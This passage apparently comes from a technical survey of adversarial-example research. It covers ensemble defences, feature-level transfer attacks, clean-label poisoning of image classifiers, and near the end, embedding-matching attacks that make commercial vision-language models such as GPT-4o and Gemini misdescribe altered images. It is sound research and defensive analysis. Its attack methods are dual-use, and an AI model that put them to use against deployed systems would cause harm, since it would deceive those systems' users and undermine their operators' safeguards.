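Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the two networks' average losses on clean images, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss either network has for the attacker's chosen label before the attack. B limits the length of the gradients, and S is the largest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

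If the loss gradients of two networks have length B and cosine similarity S, a perturbation of length ε can lower both losses by at most εB√((1 + S)/2) under the linear approximation. The best perturbation points halfway between the two descent directions. Going from parallel gradients (S = 1) to orthogonal ones (S = 0) reduces the square root only from 1 to 0.71, because one perturbation can still lower both losses.

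Suppose, for illustration, that the average losses add up to 0.4, ℓ_min is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5. The bound is then 27% for identical gradients and 22% for orthogonal ones. If the networks are less smooth, so that βε² is 1.5, the bound for orthogonal gradients rises to 50%. A lack of smoothness can therefore outweigh the benefit of different gradients.

TRS trains each pair of networks with a penalty for both properties:

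$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(\nabla J_F, \nabla J_G)| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le r}\left(\|\nabla J_F(\hat{x})\|_2 + \|\nabla J_G(\hat{x})\|_2\right)$$

The first term uses an absolute value because the raw cosine is lowest when the gradients are opposite, which would make the networks contradict each other. The second term penalises large gradients within radius r of the training image, using PGD to find the point where they are largest.

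The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. "Gradient directions only" leaves out the second term, and "Smoothing at the image only" penalises the gradients at the training image but not around it.

| Attack | DVERGE | TRS | Gradient directions only | Smoothing at the image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 63.8 | 44.2 | 56.1 | 35.8 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 37.1 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 10.5 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
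| Momentum attack, ε = 0.01 | 40.7 | 51.5 | 0.0 | 18.1 |

TRS does better than DVERGE against iterative attacks but worse against FGSM. According to the paper, this is because DVERGE mainly protects against perturbations in the gradient direction, while TRS makes the network smoother in many directions. TRS without smoothing resists a single large step but has no accuracy after 50 PGD steps, which supports this explanation and shows why FGSM is an inadequate test. Under transfer attacks with a large perturbation budget of 0.06, TRS keeps more than 25% accuracy, compared with less than 6% for the other methods.

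The momentum attack is weaker than plain PGD against both DVERGE and TRS here. That fits the earlier finding that momentum matters much more for transfer than for white-box tests.

### Attacks designed for ensembles

These white-box results probably still overstate how robust the ensembles are. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found that standard attacks, including AutoAttack, have two problems with ensembles. As with fused surrogates, averaging softmax probabilities makes the attack largely ignore members that are still nearly certain of the true class. Diversity training also makes the members' gradients point in different directions, so they can partly cancel when an attack adds them up.

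MORA adjusts each member's weight during the attack according to how easily a change in that member's output would change the ensemble's decision. The attack can succeed without fooling most of the members. Suppose two of three members give the true class 0.5 and one wrong class 0.4, while the third gives all its probability to that wrong class. Two members are right, but the ensemble's average is 0.33 for the true class and 0.6 for the wrong one.

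Yu and colleagues tested ensemble defences including ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, and most had an accuracy at or near zero on CIFAR-10 with a budget no larger than 0.02. Yang and colleagues had reported 26.3% for eight DVERGE members at 0.02. They had checked that accuracy hardly changed after 500 PGD steps, but this could not have revealed the problem, because more steps do not correct a poor choice of weights.

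MORA does not directly contradict DVERGE's results under transfer attacks, in which the attacker never uses the ensemble's own gradients. However, those results are limited because they only cover attacks from 2020 or earlier. Stronger methods such as OPS, the leading attack in the 2026 transfer benchmark, might lower the 65.0% considerably.

### Theory and re-tests with adversarial training

Most later comparisons add adversarial training to the older methods. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) also proves that an ensemble of two networks can make fewer errors than one. The theorem concerns pairs of similar images from different classes, which are hard for a smooth network to separate. It assumes that the networks have limited curvature and are reasonably good at this task. It also assumes that, in at least 42.5% of cases, a network classifies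 one image of the pair correctly and confidently but misclassifies the other with less confidence. Under these assumptions, averaging the two networks' scores or taking the larger one lowers the expected error rate on these pairs.

The theorem applies to two fully connected networks and only to the difficult pairs, so it doesn't establish that an ensemble is more robust on a whole dataset. It also doesn't show that DVERGE's kind of diversity is the best kind.

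Deng and Mu's training method, iGAT, attacks the ensemble as a whole and distributes the resulting images among the members. Members that give an image's true class a higher probability are more likely to receive it. With three members, the chances are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, from the highest probability to the lowest. iGAT also penalizes the most confident error by any member when the ensemble is wrong.

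*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT). When CEAT trains one member of a three-model ensemble, it gives more weight to images on which the other two disagree, because the member being trained is likely to decide the ensemble's prediction. If the other two assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class, a penalty on how much the attack changes the member's output can count about 55 times as much as when they agree.

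The table compares the two papers' CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of about 8/255. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Eight members, 2023 | Three members, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.1 / 35.5 | 84.2 / 36.1 |
| GAL | 80.9 / 36.8 | 79.6 / 34.7 |
| DVERGE | 85.1 / 39.2 | 85.4 / 44.3 |
| TRS | 83.2 / 9.1 | 80.4 / 39.1 |
| ADP with iGAT | 85.0 / 40.4 | – |
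| CEAT | – | 85.7 / 51.8 |

The 2023 DVERGE result almost certainly includes adversarial training, since it is close to the 85.0% and 40.8% that Yang and colleagues found for DVERGE with adversarial training and far from the 91.1% and 10.7% they found for DVERGE alone. The ADP and GAL results probably include it too. The TRS results differ by 30 points between the two papers, so the training setups for TRS must have differed as well. Adding iGAT raised DVERGE's robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 4.8 for ADP.

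DVERGE also depends less than GAL on how the members' outputs are combined. When Deng and Mu took the largest score for each class instead of averaging, DVERGE's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 39.2% to 35.2%, while GAL's fell from 36.8% to 9.3%.

CEAT's lead over DVERGE comes mostly from its underlying adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD, its three-member ensemble has 56.4% accuracy without any of the new penalties and 59.3% with the full method, compared with 48.7% for DVERGE. CEAT trains every member on attacks against the whole ensemble, whereas the version of DVERGE with adversarial training attacks each member separately. This choice seems to matter more for white-box robustness than CEAT's weighting or DVERGE's distilled images. Adding CEAT's penalties to DVERGE still raises its accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 47.3%.

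None of these re-tests used MORA, so the AutoAttack figures may also be too high. Adversarial training makes a large overestimate less likely, but the softmax problem remains whenever an ensemble averages probabilities.

### Other sources of diversity

Two successors, LAFED and FASTEN, build on DVERGE's idea but work more directly with internal features. Li, Guo and colleagues describe LAFED as using the other members' vulnerabilities to make each member's internal features less similar to theirs, and FASTEN as separating the features of different classes and reusing information from earlier in training. With the same three ResNet-20 members, LAFED reached 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and FASTEN reached 47.7%. Compared with DVERGE, LAFED's clean accuracy was slightly higher and FASTEN's was about four points lower.

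Other work changes the networks' weights or their inputs. *LOTOS* (2024) uses layer-wise orthogonalisation to promote differences between ensemble members. According to a review in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a method based on increasing the ensemble's margins did not improve on the earlier state of the art.

*Two is Better than One* (2025) reduces the computation needed by pruning a single base network in several ways, using different rules for judging which weights are important and different subsets of the training data. It then chooses a small ensemble whose members tend to fail on different images. Five pruned networks give 26 possible ensembles of two or more, so comparing them all is practical, but the number of ensembles roughly doubles with each additional network.

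*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) trains each classifier on a different subset of the input features and picks a random group of classifiers for each prediction, so an attacker can't know in advance which classifiers will vote. As with other randomised models, a fair test has to average gradients over many random choices.

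## Attacks aimed at internal features

DVERGE copies internal features to train a defence, but attackers also manipulate internal features, through either disruption or matching. Disruption pushes an image's features away from their original values, so that later layers lack the information required to recognise the object. Matching pulls the features towards those of another input, as feature distillation does, and suits an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer.

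The obvious loss for disruption is the distance between the features of the altered image z and those of the original x:

$$\max_{z}\; \|f_l(z) - f_l(x)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

This loss has two drawbacks. An attack can't start from the original image, because the squared distance has zero gradient there. The loss also rewards every large change, including changes that make the true class more likely. The attacks ILA and FIA avoid both problems by fixing a direction v in feature space and maximising

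$$v \cdot \big(f_l(z) - f_l(x)\big)$$

The gradient is Aᵀv, where A is again the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. This gradient is generally nonzero at the original image. The two attacks use different vectors for v.

### Following another attack's direction

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) introduced the intermediate-level attack (ILA) in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. ILA first runs an ordinary attack, such as I-FGSM, on the surrogate to produce an adversarial image x′. The resulting change in the features at layer l, v = f_l(x′) − f_l(x), sets the direction for a second attack, which starts again from the original image x and moves its features as far as possible along v.

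The idea is that an ordinary attack points only roughly in a direction that fools other networks, so a larger change is worth a less accurate direction. The perturbation budget prevents a larger change in pixel space, but the features at a middle layer can move much further without any extra visible change.

The loss lets the feature change differ in direction from the guide. If the guide is (3, 1), a feature change of (3, 1) scores 10, while a change of (2, 6) scores 12 although it points 53 degrees away. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) notes that ILA's results often deviate from the guide in practice. Huang and colleagues also tried a loss with separate terms for length and direction. It lowered the targets' accuracy by about one more point, but only after they tuned the balance between the terms for each network.

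The main tests of ILA use CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.015. ILA uses ten steps for the guide and ten for the second attack, and is compared with 20 steps of the attack that supplied the guide. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three target networks, with ResNet18 as the surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Target | I-FGSM | ILA, I-FGSM guide | MI-FGSM | ILA, MI-FGSM guide |
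|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 44.4 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 30.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 35.1 | 30.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6 | 35.8 | 45.1 | 37.7 |

Momentum strengthens the ordinary attack by more than ten points but makes it a slightly worse guide for ILA. The guide is worse in all 12 pairings of the four networks as surrogate and target, by 1.5 points on average. The comparison covers momentum only in the guide, because ILA's second attack takes sign steps without momentum.

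ILA transferred better, especially from early layers, when Huang and colleagues used a guide built to fool all four of their test networks at once. A real attacker could not build this guide, because it requires the target networks' gradients. The result suggests that a more transferable attack should be a better guide, which makes it more puzzling that MI-FGSM is not the better guide in the table.

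ILA's results depend heavily on the layer, which Huang and colleagues choose without using any target model. They run ILA at each layer of the surrogate and measure the ratio of its feature change to the guide's. They then pick the latest layer at which this ratio peaks. With I-FGSM or MI-FGSM as the guide, the chosen layer was the best one for three of the four surrogates. For GoogLeNet, it was at most 1.3 points worse than the best.

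### Weighting features by importance

FIA, the feature importance-aware attack, takes its direction from the network's own gradients. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, ask how much each activation contributes to s_y, the logit of the true class. They make N copies of the image with randomly chosen pixels blacked out, compute the gradient of s_y with respect to the activations for each copy, and add the gradients up:

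$$w = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s_y(x \odot M_n)}{\partial f_l}, \qquad \min_z \; \sum_i w_i\, f_{l,i}(z)$$

Here Mₙ is the mask for copy n, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and C rescales the weights to length 1. In the general loss, v = −w.

If an activation is 4 and its weight is 0.5, a distance loss has the same value whether the activation rises to 6 or falls to 2. Under the linear approximation, the rise adds 1 to the true class's logit and the fall subtracts 1, so only the fall helps the attacker. FIA lowers activations with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Masking is meant to remove weights that reflect quirks of the surrogate. A weight that stays near 0.5 in every masked copy remains large in the sum, while one that keeps changing sign mostly cancels.

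Wang, Guo and colleagues minimise this loss with MI-FGSM, using ten steps, μ = 1 and a budget of 16. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM on the ordinary loss fooled Inception v4 on 41.6% of images, compared with 60.3% for an attack on plain feature distance and 83.5% for FIA. On VGG-16 the figures were 38.6%, 38.5% and 71.4%, so disrupting features without weights brought no gain there. In an ablation comparing plain distance, weights from the unmasked image and weights from masked copies, weights from masked copies were clearly best in every case.

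The ablations do not vary the momentum. One hint that momentum does not always help is that Wang, Guo and colleagues turned it off when they ran a competing attack, which spreads its changes over patches of pixels, against adversarially trained networks. They were following earlier advice that momentum may hinder the attack on such networks.

### Momentum on the feature weights

FIA computes its weights once, from the original image, although the features change as the attack proceeds. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, recompute them at every step and accumulate them. Their attack, FMAA, therefore has two accumulators:

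$$\beta_{t+1} = \lambda\,\beta_t + \frac{\nabla_{f_l} J(z_t, y)}{\|\nabla_{f_l} J(z_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_z \sum_i \beta_{t+1,i}\, f_{l,i}(z_t)}{\big\|\nabla_z \sum_i \beta_{t+1,i}\, f_{l,i}(z_t)\big\|_1}, \qquad z_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{z_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The accumulator β has one entry per activation and replaces FIA's fixed weights, so it changes the loss. The accumulator g, the standard one from MI-FGSM, has one entry per pixel value and changes how the attack minimises that loss. Either can be used without the other. If λ = 0, the weights depend only on the current image, and if μ = 0, each pixel update depends only on the current gradient.

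The printed algorithm has a sign error. The paper describes J as the training loss, such as cross-entropy, but minimising the weighted sum would then lower the cross-entropy and make the image easier to classify. Given the reported success rates, the code presumably uses the true-class logit for J, as FIA does, or maximises the sum instead.

He and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 4 and found that 1.0 to 1.5 worked best for all four targets they tried. They settled on 1.1. A value above 1 gives old gradients more weight than new ones, so as λ grows, the gradient from the original image comes to dominate β and FMAA approaches FIA. The first of ten gradients has 75% of the total weight at λ = 4 and 15% at λ = 1.1. The best weights thus lie between FIA's and those of the current image alone. The sweep over μ by Dong and colleagues also peaked at an intermediate value.

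With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FMAA's success rate averaged 86.2% on nine undefended networks, including the surrogate, and 53.3% on five adversarially trained ones, which is 9.1 and 6.7 points higher than FIA's. FMAA also computes about 310 gradients per image, compared with 40 for FIA, because it computes 30 masked gradients at each of ten steps and FIA computes 30 only once. The ablations vary λ, the layer and the masking but keep μ at 1, so they show what applying momentum to the weights adds, but not what applying it to the pixels adds.

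### Feature attacks in the 2026 benchmark

These gains are smaller in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which by default uses MI-FGSM to run attacks that introduce a new loss. The table gives success rates in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. As before, the second column excludes ResNet-50.

| Attack | Published average | Without ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
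| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| ILA | 37.7 | 34.5 | 68.7 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| FIA | 38.6 | 36.2 | 71.2 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| FMAA | 48.6 | 45.8 | 80.1 | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| P2FA | 69.3 | 66.8 | 97.9 | 43.7 | 22.2 |
| BFA | 71.6 | 68.9 | 94.1 | 52.7 | 26.0 |

Some of the published averages don't match the individual rates. ILA's published average is slightly worse than plain MI-FGSM's and FIA's is hardly better, but ILA's 13 rates average 39.4% and FIA's 41.0%, so both are a little ahead of MI-FGSM. BFA's rates average 71.1%, which narrows its lead over P2FA to less than two points.

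The averages also hide differences between targets. On VGG-16, a convolutional network like the surrogate, ILA and FIA beat MI-FGSM by 11 and 13 points, but on the transformer ViT and against DiffPure they do slightly worse than MI-FGSM. This would make sense if a middle layer of ResNet-50 computes features that other convolutional networks also use but transformers mostly don't. It may also explain part of the gap between the benchmark and the original papers, whose targets were all convolutional. It can't explain all of the gap, because even on Inception v3, a convolutional network, FIA's lead over MI-FGSM was 28 points in the original paper with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and is 3 points in the benchmark with ResNet-50. Different network weights and a different choice of layer are possible causes.

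How an attack estimates importance seems to matter more than the form of the loss. RPA keeps FIA's loss but computes the weights from copies of the image in which patches of various sizes, rather than single pixels, are masked out. It averages 59.5%, about 21 points more than FIA.

### What BFA and P2FA change

*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BFA. According to the benchmark's description, BFA computes its weights from the intermediate images of an iterative attack, whereas FIA uses masked copies of the original image. This is meant to suppress features that only the surrogate relies on and strengthen those that other networks share. BFA also changes FIA's loss to distinguish positive from negative factors in the weighted features.

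Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that the earlier attacks take many steps in pixel space but achieve only about as much as a single step in feature space along the direction of importance. This is easy to see in FIA's loss, where the weights never change, so the attack tries to push the features along the same straight line in all ten pixel steps. The description fits FMAA less well because FMAA updates its weights.

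P2FA moves the features directly, several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for an image that produces the moved features. This search is a kind of feature matching in which the attack constructs the target activations, and no real image needs to have them.

Neither method is clearly better. Shaar and colleagues ran both as baselines for their own attack and averaged the results over nine networks, including the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, P2FA reached 83.4% and BFA 82.7%. With VGG-16, BFA reached 78.9% and P2FA 67.5%, while ILPD, an attack that mixes the features of the original and altered images, scored slightly higher than both at 79.3%. BFA also did better than P2FA on ViT with all three surrogates. In the benchmark, both remain well behind OPS.

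None of these comparisons shows what momentum contributes. The benchmark does not include runs of BFA or P2FA without momentum, and P2FA changes the optimisation itself, so the MI-FGSM default may not apply to it in the usual form. One of the few direct remarks about momentum in this literature comes from Shaar and colleagues, who found Adam more effective than gradient descent with momentum for a different kind of attack, which optimises an image's compressed code.

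### Intermediate layers in a white-box attack

An attacker who has the target's weights can also use its internal features. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu) attaches small classifiers to a network's intermediate layers and trains them to predict the label from the activations there. In the simplest version, PGD then maximises the loss of one of these classifiers without using the network's real output.

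This attack was tested with 100 steps on seven published defences that had reported high accuracy under PGD. Images made by attacking an early block were often misclassified, and several of the defences were far less accurate than under ordinary PGD. In a conventionally trained network, attacking the 17th convolutional layer disturbed the activations by an amount that grew through the later layers.

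Yu and colleagues conclude that a network's loss can be flat around an image while its features are not. For some of the seven defenses, the attack may instead work because the attacker trains a classifier with its own logits and loss, which bypasses a masked output. These defenses include feature scattering and the control of level sets, on which Auto-PGD worked much better with the DLR loss than with cross-entropy. Comparing the attack with PGD on the DLR loss would help to separate the two explanations.

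The full method, LAFEAT, combines the intermediate classifiers with momentum, a substitute loss, a step-size schedule and attacks on several target classes. Against TRADES, a form of adversarial training, it matched the best result at the time on the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard. This is better evidence than its results against the seven weaker defences. Momentum is one of several borrowed components, so this result does not isolate its effect.

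### Poisoning a training set by feature matching

Matching can also do harm before a model is finished. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds images to the training set and leaves the test image alone. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that the added images can carry correct labels. Suppose the attacker wants a network to call one particular photograph of a fish a dog. The poison is a picture that still looks like a dog, so anyone checking the data would label it "dog", but its features are close to those of the fish:

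$$\min_{z}\; \|f(z) - f(x)\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|z - x_s\|_2^2$$

Here x is the fish, x_s is the dog photograph, f gives the activations of the last layer before the output, and γ sets how closely the poison must resemble the dog. This is the earlier matching problem with a penalty in place of the budget. Training on the poison moves the boundary between the classes until the poison is on the dog side. The fish has nearly the same features, so it tends to end up on that side too.

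The attack works best when the victim reuses an existing network and retrains only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with Inception v3 on dogs and fish, targeting each of 1,099 test images in turn. A single poisoned training image succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so checking test accuracy would not have revealed the attack. They point out that this setting favours the attacker because the last layer has more weights (2,048) than there are training images (1,801), so it can fit every image, including the poisoned one.

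The optimiser is gradient descent without momentum, with an extra operation that pulls the image back towards the dog. A projected gradient descent version, which clips every pixel to within 2 grey levels of the original, also succeeded every time. Momentum was evidently not necessary in this setting, but a success rate that is already 100% can't show whether it would help.

A single poison no longer works when the victim retrains the whole network, because the early layers change until the poison's features return to those of its own class, while the target's features stay where they were. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using 50 poisons, each containing a faint copy of the target image, so the attack no longer relied on hidden features alone. It made a small CIFAR-10 network mistake a bird for a dog about 60% of the time. When the goal was to have aeroplanes classified as frogs,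 it succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and on 70% of those the network had been least sure about.

The matched features depend on the network that produced them. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the victim's feature extractor, and aims to create poisons that work without it. It uses several networks at once and normalises the feature distance in each so that a network with large activations doesn't dominate the total.

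Defenders can use the feature match to find the poisons. A frog image whose features match an aeroplane's will have aeroplanes as its neighbours in feature space but "frog" as its label. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) checks whether a training image's label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours. The closer the match, the more the poison should stand out. Retraining all the layers is also a partial defence, since the single poison failed against it.

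### Misleading vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in words, with no fixed list of classes. An attacker who wants it to describe a picture wrongly therefore has no class logit to raise. Matching internal features avoids this problem because the attacker can use another picture to represent the wrong answer.

Matching the activations of a middle layer one by one is a poor way to carry out a targeted feature-space attack. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) points out that these activations keep the layout of the image, so Euclidean distance is inaccurate when an object has shifted or turned. If one channel is (0, 5, 0, 0) for one picture and (0, 0, 5, 0) for another, the distance is 7.1, although both pictures contain the same thing in slightly different places. The channel's mean and variance are the same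 for both, and the paper proposes aligning such statistics instead.

Attacks on vision-language models usually avoid the problem by matching embeddings. An embedding is a single list of numbers that an image encoder produces to summarise a whole picture. For a closed commercial model, the surrogates are publicly available encoders E₁ to E_K. In general form, the attack on a source image x_s with target image x is

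$$\max_{z}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(E_k(z),\, E_k(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attack succeeds if the closed model describes the target image when shown the altered source image. This requires the closed model to represent images similarly enough to the public encoders.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The paper also compares ensembles of similar encoders with ensembles of different ones. In one of these configurations, the attack succeeded on 85% of images against GPT-4o and 76% against Google's Gemini 2.0, but stayed below 25% on every measure against Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The success rate of a surrogate-based attack on one commercial model is therefore little guide to its success on another. All of these models are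 from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

The figures also depend heavily on what counts as success. Besides the overall rate, the paper reports how often the model's answer contains the target image's keywords, at three levels of strictness. In the same configuration, these rates were 70%, 43% and 14% for GPT-4o, and 65%, 46% and 5% for Gemini 2.0. The altered image usually makes the model mention something from the target image, but seldom produces a description that fully matches it.

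Related attacks alter an image and its caption together to mislead models that match pictures with text. Tao, Dai and colleagues review four of them, Co-Attack, SGA, DRA and SA-AET, and observe that each new method diversifies the samples more elaborately but keeps PGD as the optimiser. The optimiser deserves more attention, since MDCS made a strong existing attack on such models more successful by changing its step sizes. The effect of momentum on embedding matching still needs to be tested separately.
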